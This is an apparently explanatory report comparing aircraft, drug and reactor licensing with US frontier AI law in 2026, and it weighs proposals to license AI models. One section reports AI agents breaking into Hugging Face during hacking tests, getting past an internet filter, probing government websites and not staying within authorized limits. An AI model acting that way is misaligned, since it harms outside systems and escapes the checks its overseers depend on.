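# Licensing and the power to halt AI: what aircraft, drug and reactor law has that AI law lacks

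## How suspending a license stops aircraft, drugs and reactors

A license is official permission that the law requires for an activity. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies must act, also counts certificates, approvals, permits and registrations as licenses. Regulators mostly stop an airliner, a drug trial or a nuclear reactor by suspending a license. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, don't need a license in the United States, so officials who want to stop one of these models must find another legal basis, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it halted two models built by Anthropic. People disagree about whether Congress should require a license for such models, create a power to halt them without one, or do neither, and the dispute depends a good deal on how the older licenses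 work.

In aircraft, drug and reactor law, Congress first forbids an activity to everyone, and a license then lifts the ban for one holder on stated terms. When the agency suspends the license, the ban applies to that holder again, and a holder who carries on breaks a law that was already in force. The agency does not have to write a new prohibition or persuade a judge first. A license that works this way is a licensing hook. The broader term, halt order, covers any binding government order to stop developing, offering or using a product, whether or not a license exists.

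### Aircraft

An American airliner flies under several licenses at once. Under section 44704 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum safety standards. The applicant must run any tests the FAA considers necessary. A production certificate then allows the manufacturer to build duplicates. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues when it finds that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. Under the federal regulation titled *Duration*, the airworthiness certificate normally lasts as long as the aircraft stays registered, unless the owner surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it.

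Section 44711 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions and exemption*, prohibits anyone from flying a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate in force, or in violation of the certificate's terms. Airlines also need an operating certificate, and pilots need their own certificates.

Section 44709 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA reinspect an aircraft at any time and amend, suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides that air safety and the public interest require it. Ordinarily, the FAA must first give the holder its reasons and hear the answer. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, which puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the order takes effect at once and the holder can contest it afterward. The holder has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists. The Board must answer that question within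 five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days of its filing. A court can then review the Board's decision.

The best-known suspension followed the crash of American Airlines Flight 191. On May 25, 1979, the left engine and the pylon holding it to the wing tore off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 during take-off from Chicago, and all 271 people on board died. Circuit Judge Robb (1981) recounted what followed in *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond*. The FAA ordered inspections on May 28 and more thorough ones the next day. Inspectors found cracked pylon mountings on other aircraft. At 2:20 a.m. on June 6, FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond concluded that he had to suspend the type certificate. A regional FAA director handed the order to the president of McDonnell Douglas in his Los Angeles office at 3:48 a.m., according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

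The legal threshold was low. In its order, the FAA (1979) suspended type certificate A22WE because it had reason to believe that the DC-10 "may not meet" the certificate's requirements, without claiming to have proved the aircraft unsafe. The suspension was to last until the Administrator found that the DC-10 did meet them. According to Robb, the order also ended the effect of the airworthiness certificate of every DC-10 on the American register, so the standing ban on flying without an effective certificate grounded them all. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that 138 aircraft at eight US airlines were grounded for 37 days. Because the order applied to the type, it covered every DC-10, whether or not that aircraft was defective. McDonnell Douglas protested that the defects had appeared only on the earlier, shorter-range aircraft and that the FAA had grounded many others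 for no reason.

A suspension, however, covers only aircraft on the country's own register. To keep foreign DC-10s out, the FAA needed a separate rule, *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40*, which barred any DC-10 from US airspace. Several foreign regulators had followed the American lead. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority suspended the certificates of British DC-10s, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1979). By late June, the British and other European authorities had agreed on an inspection program and cleared their aircraft to fly, but the United States still refused them entry. The foreign airlines sued. Judge Robb and his colleagues ruled that the refusal breached the Chicago Convention, the 1944 aviation treaty that requires states to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates if they were issued under standards that meet the agreed minimum.

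Forty years later the FAA stopped another airliner by a different legal route. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone on board. The FAA's grounding order of March 13, 2019, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), prohibited US airlines from operating the MAX anywhere and everyone else from operating it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flight but not take off again. The order does not mention suspending the type certificate, which therefore appears to have stayed in place. The agency relied on its general authority to issue safety orders and on section 46105(c), in the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* provision. That section allows an Administrator who believes there is an air safety emergency to issue orders immediately, with or without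 notice, as long as the agency also begins a proceeding about the emergency immediately.

The FAA's third instrument, and the one it uses first, is the airworthiness directive, a binding rule about a product with an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), an operator breaks the law each time it flies an aircraft that does not meet the directive. If the directive demands an inspection "before further flight", the aircraft is grounded until somebody inspects it, but every certificate remains in force. In 2025 the FAA used this method on the MD-11, MD-10 and DC-10, a family of aircraft that had previously been grounded by suspension. Emergency directive 2025-23-53 prohibited further flight until operators had inspected each aircraft and made any repairs by an approved method, the trade magazine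 Airways reported.

In aviation, a halt does not require suspending a license, but the FAA backed its 2019 order grounding the MAX with the threat of revoking licenses. It addressed the order largely to certificated operators, and airlines and pilots that flew a MAX risked losing their certificates. Individuals and small firms faced civil penalties of up to $13,333 a flight, a modest sum compared with the loss of an operating certificate.

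### Drugs

Drug law has the same basic structure, but with a large gap. Section 505(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US drug statute, forbids anyone to ship a new drug in interstate commerce unless an approved application for that drug is in effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves an application on evidence, chiefly from trials in people, that the drug is safe and works for its stated use. Under section 505(e), the FDA must withdraw approval, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if experience or new tests show that the drug is unsafe, if new information leaves too little evidence that it works, or if the application contained an untrue statement of material fact.

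Such hearings can be slow, and Congress added a faster power to the same subsection. If the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary may suspend an approval immediately, but must then offer the company an expedited hearing. Congress barred the Secretary from delegating this power, so the head of the FDA cannot use it.

Secretaries have hardly ever used their power to suspend a drug's approval either. The standard example is phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. In July 1977 Joseph Califano, Secretary of what was then the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, suspended its approval. Even this emergency action gave doctors about 90 days to move their patients to other treatments. A federal district court declined to block the suspension, and the FDA later completed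 the ordinary withdrawal. One likely reason the power is so rarely used is that manufacturers who know their approval is at risk, and who also face lawsuits from patients, have good reason to pull a dangerous drug when the FDA asks. This is hard to prove, since an unused power leaves little evidence.

The FDA routinely stops drug trials. An unapproved drug cannot lawfully cross state lines even for research, so the sponsor of a trial files an investigational new drug application, which exempts the drug from the ban for the study. The exemption takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. Because the sponsor doesn't need express approval, this is a lighter sort of license than a type certificate. The FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order that a proposed trial may not start or that a running one may not continue. Under the FDA's rule on holds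 (section 312.42 of Title 21 of the federal regulations), the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. If the agency puts a running trial on hold, the sponsor may recruit no new subjects for the drug and should take existing patients off it, unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

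A license controls what its holder may do next, so retrieving products already sold requires a separate power. Suspending a drug's approval makes further shipments unlawful, but it does not bring back the medicine already in pharmacies and homes. Congress has authorized mandatory recalls for some classes of product, including medical devices, biological products and, since 2018, controlled substances, but the FDA has no general power to order recalls of ordinary drugs. Instead, it asks the company to recall them, and companies nearly always agree. If a company refuses, the government can ask a court to seize the stock or issue an injunction.

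### Reactors

The ban on unlicensed reactors is the broadest of the three. Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act makes it unlawful to manufacture, possess, use, transfer, import or export a reactor without a license, now issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Because the ban covers possession, a reactor that produces no power still needs a license.

Section 186 lets the NRC revoke a license for a material false statement in the application, failure to build or run the plant according to the license, or violation of the Act or the NRC's rules. The NRC may also revoke a license because of conditions, however they come to light, that would have justified refusing it in the first place. This may be the most powerful ground, because it requires an operator to stay qualified for as long as it holds the license. In cases of extreme importance to national defense or to public health and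 safety, the section also lets the NRC take back the nuclear material, or enter the plant and operate it, before any of the usual procedures.

The NRC's rule on orders, section 2.202 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, sets out the procedure. The Commission serves the licensee with an order stating the violation or hazard and the proposed action, and the licensee may answer and demand a hearing. The Commission may make the order effective immediately, giving its reasons, if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this or that the violation was willful. The licensee can then ask the presiding officer to lift the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence.

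In March 1987 the NRC used an immediately effective order to shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The order suspended the authority to produce power but left the rest of the license in force, because reactor fuel needs cooling and guarding long after a shutdown and the license requires the operator to provide both. A regulator that revoked the whole license would lose much of its control over the operator.

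### What a license adds to a ban

Licensing aircraft does several things that banning unsafe ones and prosecuting the people who fly them would not. These things matter most in the first hours of an emergency.

Licensing lets the agency know whom to call. The FAA could wake the president of McDonnell Douglas at night because that one company held certificate A22WE, and the agency knew which airlines operated the aircraft. Licensing also puts the safety file in the government's hands before anything goes wrong. Section 44704 of the U.S. Code now requires an applicant for a large airliner's type certificate to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the crew. Congress added this requirement after the MAX crashes, in which such a system played a central part. After certification, the holder must also report newly discovered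 information that would materially change what it filed, and a knowing violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. If the file is incomplete, the agency can use the license as leverage to get what is missing. On June 7, 1979, the day after the suspension, the FAA formally demanded material about maintenance from the airlines and about the original certification from McDonnell Douglas.

A license also carries conditions, so the agency has options short of a full stop. The FAA can write safety terms into any of the three aircraft certificates, and flying in breach of a term is as unlawful as flying with no certificate. The DC-10 returned to service in July 1979 under new directives that required mechanics to check certain pylon bearings at least every 100 flight hours. The FAA also declared unairworthy any aircraft on which mechanics installed the engine and pylon as a single assembly,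 because investigators had linked the cracks to maintenance crews who moved the two together on a forklift.

An applicant for a license must prove that the aircraft, drug or reactor meets the standard, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. After a suspension, who bears the burden of proof depends on the regime. The FDA's hearing rules place it on whoever contends that the drug is safe and effective, which in practice means the company. The National Transportation Safety Board's rules place it on the FAA when a holder appeals a suspension, and the NRC's rules place it on the party that proposed the order. In all three regimes, the product stays idle while an emergency suspension is in force, so unresolved doubt works in the regulator's favor.

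Because a license rests on published criteria, a suspended holder knows roughly what it has to show to get the license back. A sponsor under a clinical hold can submit a complete response to the FDA's objections and is entitled to an answer within 30 days. The 737 MAX returned to service in a similar way, through its type certificate, although the FAA had grounded it under a separate emergency power and never suspended the certificate. According to the rescission notice, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the agency proposed corrective action in August 2020, took public comments, approved an amended type design on November 17 and issued a final directive the next day. New aircraft had to match the amended design, existing American ones needed the corrective work before further flight, and airlines had to complete new pilot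 training.

Federal law also protects license holders. Section 558(c) of Title 5, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, applies to federal licenses generally. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may warrant the action and a chance to demonstrate or achieve compliance. These requirements do not apply to willful violations or when public health, interest or safety requires otherwise, which covers most emergency suspensions. In those cases the protection comes afterwards. A drug company gets an expedited hearing, a reactor operator can file a motion against the suspension's immediate effect, and the holder of an aircraft certificate can seek a five-day review.

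Boeing and the airlines had less than that in 2019. Congress exempted emergency orders under section 46105(c) of the U.S. Code from the subchapter of the Administrative Procedure Act that contains section 558(c). The only review the FAA described in its order was a petition to a federal court of appeals within 60 days. Companies thus tend to get more review, and get it sooner, when a regulator suspends a license than when it relies on an emergency power alone, which gives them some reason to prefer suspension.

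### Models, weights and access

Frontier AI models differ from aircraft, drugs and reactors in ways that matter to any attempt to apply these legal tools to AI. A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The developer produces them by training, in which thousands of specialized chips adjust the numbers over weeks or months until the model becomes good at predicting text, and often images or computer code as well. Further training shapes how the model responds to requests. Training takes a great deal of money and electricity, but the weights are a computer file that can be copied cheaply, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

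Developers let other people use a model in two main ways. The first is through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. The weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run, so the developer can cut off one customer or all of them. The second is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can then run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot switch those copies off.

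A developer can also use a model within its own company, before release or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Staff may have the model write software, analyze experiments or help build its successor, and may do so for months while nobody outside the company has access.

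## What US law requires of a frontier model before release

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law requiring a developer to get permission before training a frontier model, using it internally or selling access to it. A presidential order and a signed pledge provide for voluntary cooperation by developers, and three states have passed disclosure laws. Federal agencies could also apply some of their older powers to a model, mostly after something has gone wrong.

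### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

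The government gets access for up to 30 days before the model's release to trusted partners, rather than before its release to the public. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order has no provision for a bad test result and gives no official the power to delay the model or demand a repair. A developer that stays out of the framework breaks no rule. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

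Section 3(c) limits only what agencies can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority they already have by law, so an agency with a suitable statute could still use it against a model, even after a favorable review.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers therefore have no public threshold to check a model against. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests an approach borrowed from export rules on computer hardware, in which the tests stay classified but the government publishes a simple screen based on computing power or capability,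 so that companies know when to expect a review.

### Whether the framework is a license in practice

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks the word "voluntary" is inaccurate. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) bases this claim largely on the timing of events. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to halt two Anthropic models. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news", since OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The Center concludes that the president now controls the standards, the early users and the release dates.

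Some lawyers had expected something similar. A commentary on Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, warned that participation might be nearly mandatory, because a developer that declined would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but found that it set up a substantial system for review before release.

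The Center is right that GPT-5.6 was finished but waited 12 days for an official's go-ahead, much as a new airliner waits for its certificate. Its view that the June 12 action contradicted section 3(c) is less convincing, because Commerce acted under export control law, which section 5 did not change.

Another difference from licensing, and the most important one for a halt, is that OpenAI would have broken no standing ban by going ahead with the full launch on June 26, and the government would have had no license that it could suspend. OpenAI also had no published criteria to meet and none of the protections that the Administrative Procedure Act gives license holders. The Center objects to much the same gaps and asks Congress for disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

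"Pressure backed by export controls" is probably a better description than "licensing". It is hard to judge how strong that pressure is from one delayed launch, particularly as OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. Companies also have other reasons to be cautious. The Defense Department has been fighting in court since February to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that threatens a company's government business.

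### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported.

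The Accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and that the Accord sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor or evaluator. Problems must be "remediated", but the company need not withdraw the model in the meantime. The signatories say it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

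The administration has since added deadlines but no penalties. On October 4 Trump announced a task force under the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period ending in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On December 3 officials met the signatories. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The wording on the board committees was softer, saying only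 that the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same January date.

Federal review itself remained voluntary in mid-November, when MeriTalk reported on a newly introduced bill that would make it compulsory.

### The state laws

California was the first to act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* lists its law as enacted on September 29, 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do to reduce that risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property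 in a single incident. Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it.

According to the National Law Review, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and every three months large developers must send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed from internal use of their models.

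No California official approves the framework or the model. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a prohibited false statement or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it. For comparison, OpenAI was raising money in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A developer sets the thresholds in its framework and can revise them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If a new model crosses a threshold, the developer could probably make the release lawful by changing the threshold. The Attorney General might be able to obtain an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts block unlawful business practices. This approach appears untested against a frontier developer,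 and the court would be enforcing the developer's disclosures and its own framework rather than a public safety standard.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's pattern. The table draws on the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which appeared while SB 315 was awaiting signature. The bill has since become law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
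|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Register ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
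| Power to refuse or withdraw permission | None | None reported | None reported |

The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. Registration comes closest to a license, but officials could use it to halt a model only if they could reject or cancel a registration, and the Forum describes only a duty to keep the filing current. The bill New York's legislature originally passed, in June 2025, forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

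*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, defends the Californian design as a way to learn, while accepting that SB 53 should not be the final step. Companies know most about the technology, so the state lets them devise their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it. Better evidence would help a regulator decide when to stop a model, but none of the three states has given a regulator the power to make that decision.

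### Older federal powers

The federal government could use several general powers to stop a model in some circumstances. Congress wrote all of them for other purposes, and each requires the government to establish something before it can stop the model.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. To prove deception, it must show that a company misled consumers about something that mattered to them. To prove unfairness, it must show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits did not outweigh it. The agency can try the case before its own administrative judge and then order the company to stop. If waiting would do harm, it can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, but it must show that it will probably win and that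 the injunction serves the public interest.

The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition, and required the company to destroy the recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accepted a similar term in 2023, along with a five-year ban on facial recognition surveillance. Both companies agreed to these orders, so the cases are weak evidence that a court would impose deletion on a developer that contested it. Both cases also depended on how the company had treated consumers and their data. The FTC would find it much harder to get a frontier model deleted for being good at breaking into computers if the model was honestly advertised and lawfully trained.

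A court can issue an injunction against almost any conduct, including the operation of a model, but only if somebody brings a claim under an existing law. To get a preliminary injunction, the plaintiff ordinarily has to show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness and the public interest favor granting it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, allows some victims to sue for an injunction. Trump's June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the Act's main offenses require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is difficult to prove when a model attacks a system that nobody told it to attack.

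Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies put defense orders first and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. He could conceivably stop a training run by assigning its chips to other work. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. An order to switch off a model because it is dangerous would stretch a law meant to increase supply. President Biden's 2023 order used the Act more modestly, to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

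The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president could use the Act to cut off a developer's foreign customers or keep a foreign developer's service out of the country, but it mostly doesn't cover an American company serving Americans. The Act also exempts information and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok, and a developer whose product generates text would surely raise it too.

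### Who has stopped models in 2026

Apart from the June export-control order, the prominent halts of 2026 were company decisions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

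In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

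OpenAI gave up a lot by taking these steps, which show that a developer can stop its own systems faster than most of the legal routes above would allow. But OpenAI also chose what to pause, and it used its own confidence as the test for restarting. It had the same discretion earlier in the year, when its executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times investigation that Basu described.

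## The case for requiring a license first

Supporters of licensing argue that without it, officials who want to stop a model already in use must discover that it is dangerous, gather enough evidence to defend an order in court and find a statute that fits. The model keeps running while they do this. A license requirement shifts much of this work to the developer, which must show that the model is safe enough before starting. If that later looks doubtful, officials can revoke the license.

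A license of this kind screens models before anyone uses them and makes them easier to stop afterwards. Most of the academic work is about screening, but a license could help officials stop a model even if the screening was weak.

### The academic proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for regulating frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely available, and a model can spread quickly to people who get around its safeguards. All three are reasons to act early. If a regulator waits for evidence of harm, that evidence may be a successful cyberattack, and by then strangers may have copies of the weights.

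The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They suggested that governments might enforce safety standards by "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". The case for including development is that a license to deploy may come too late, because a thief could take the weights during training or the developer could use the model internally for months before asking to release it. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a rule that covered only public release would not have applied to the test.

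Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. They chose "could" because many precautions have to be in place before anyone knows what a model can do. In 2023 they did not think any deployed model had reached that level, but they advised regulators to assume the next generation might. A licensing system would make the developer rebut that assumption, whereas under most existing law the government has to prove the danger is real.

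The paper is more cautious about the remedy than about the problem. It makes a case for considering licensing but doesn't offer a finished design. Licensing is one option it presents, alongside a supervisory authority that could identify and punish violations. The paper raises concerns about both stifling innovation and moving too slowly, and it states that its own definition is too imprecise to use in regulation.

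*Certified Safe* (2024) offers a scheme for approval regulation of AI, modeled mainly on the FAA's type certification of aircraft. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

The process would begin with a training authorization, which a developer would need before training any model with more than some large amount of computation. To get it, the developer would describe the model, set out a training timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would progress and let the regulator verify the agreed safety and security measures.

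During training, the regulator would monitor the process and draw up a "certification basis", a list of the requirements the model had to meet before anyone could lawfully deploy it. Meanwhile, the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each requirement. The experiments would take place after training, and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions of lawful use and the safety measures the developer had to maintain.

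Dividing the process into stages would help officials who might need to halt a model. They could compare the developer's forecast with the model's measured capabilities at checkpoints during training. If there was a surprising jump, they might notice it while the weights were still on the developer's machines. They could then presumably withdraw the training authorization, a much narrower step than ordering a company to stop its AI work.

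*Certified Safe* argues that an approval requirement would suit the frontier AI industry. Training a frontier model costs so much that a regulator would have only a few to examine, and developers already follow a fairly standard sequence of steps. They also know far more about their models than the government or the public does, and the requirement would make them share some of that knowledge.

*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation as evidence that approval works, because it had suffered only two deaths since 2010 despite more than ten million flights a year. This figure overstates the benefit of licensing. It leaves out the 346 people who died abroad on the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, and flying is safe partly because of pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation. Later, in January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington,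 killing 67 people, and better type certification would probably not have saved them.

A bigger problem is that the design depends on tests that perhaps nobody knows how to write. The main challenges *Certified Safe* lists include drawing up a comprehensive set of requirements and creating reliable experiments for each one. It also warns that developers might deploy models without approval, for example within their own companies, and that a compute threshold might fail to filter out safe models. Its most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluation techniques, start specifying what makes a model ready to deploy, and better track and detect large uses of computing power, all of which has to happen before a regulator could run the system well.

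### When approval works

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the drug comparison more skeptically in *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe approval regulation as combining minimum requirements for experiments with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly.

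Their first difficulty is defining the product. A drug company tests a fixed compound at a stated dose, but a model can change after approval, when a customer trains it further or connects it to new tools. They also doubt that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on the worst harms from AI, which makes it hard to decide how much testing is enough. A model may also harm people who never used it, whereas a drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it. Finally, several companies may build, adapt and deploy the same model, so it is less clear which should hold the license.

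Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these difficulties. Their analysis suggests that approval works best when the regulator can say exactly what the product is and when experiments reveal its main dangers at an acceptable cost. Frontier models don't yet meet either condition very well.

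These are serious objections to screening, but they matter less if the license is meant as a way to stop a model. A dangerous drug trial can get past screening because the FDA did not object in time, but the agency can still put it on hold. Congress could create a similar license for AI. Developers would get it by identifying themselves, describing the model and accepting certain conditions, and an agency could suspend it on stated grounds. This would keep few dangerous models off the market at the start, but officials would know whom to call, and a developer that kept running its model after a suspension would be breaking the law.

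A license with such a light entry test has weaknesses. If nobody can say what a safe model looks like, the agency has little to guide it in deciding whether to suspend a license, and the developer has no clear way to earn it back. People might also take the license to mean that the government had found the model safe.

Even when a license is required, the government sometimes has to prove its case, as the FAA must when a certificate holder appeals. In an emergency, though, the aircraft stays on the ground during the appeal. This is probably the best argument for licensing AI, since a model that keeps running during a long court case could do a great deal of harm.

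### The proposals in Washington

Members of Congress have been proposing licenses for AI since 2023, but most of the recent bills with pre-release requirements would only let the government examine the model. The table omits two bills led by Senator Mark Warner, which come up below.

| Proposal | Who must apply or submit, and to whom | Test | If officials stay silent | Permission they could suspend |
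|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Developers of advanced or high-risk models, to an independent body | Risk management, testing and incident reporting | Not specified | Yes, in principle |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | AI companies, to Congress or a new authority | Public-interest conditions, plus safety tests for high-risk systems | No approval, so no release of a high-risk system | Probably; charters also need renewal |
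| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders-Casar) | Developers of advanced AI, to a new agency | Rules that the agency would write | The pause continues until the agency has rules | Depends on those rules |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, to the Energy Department | Cooperation with federal testing | Deployment apparently allowed | No |
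| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer-Lawler) | Developers of covered models, to the National Security Agency | Carrying out the agency's recommendations | Deployment allowed after the deadline | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act outline (Jacobs-Maloy-Beyer) | No application reported | Safety framework and outside checks | No permission needed | No, but an emergency power to stop models |

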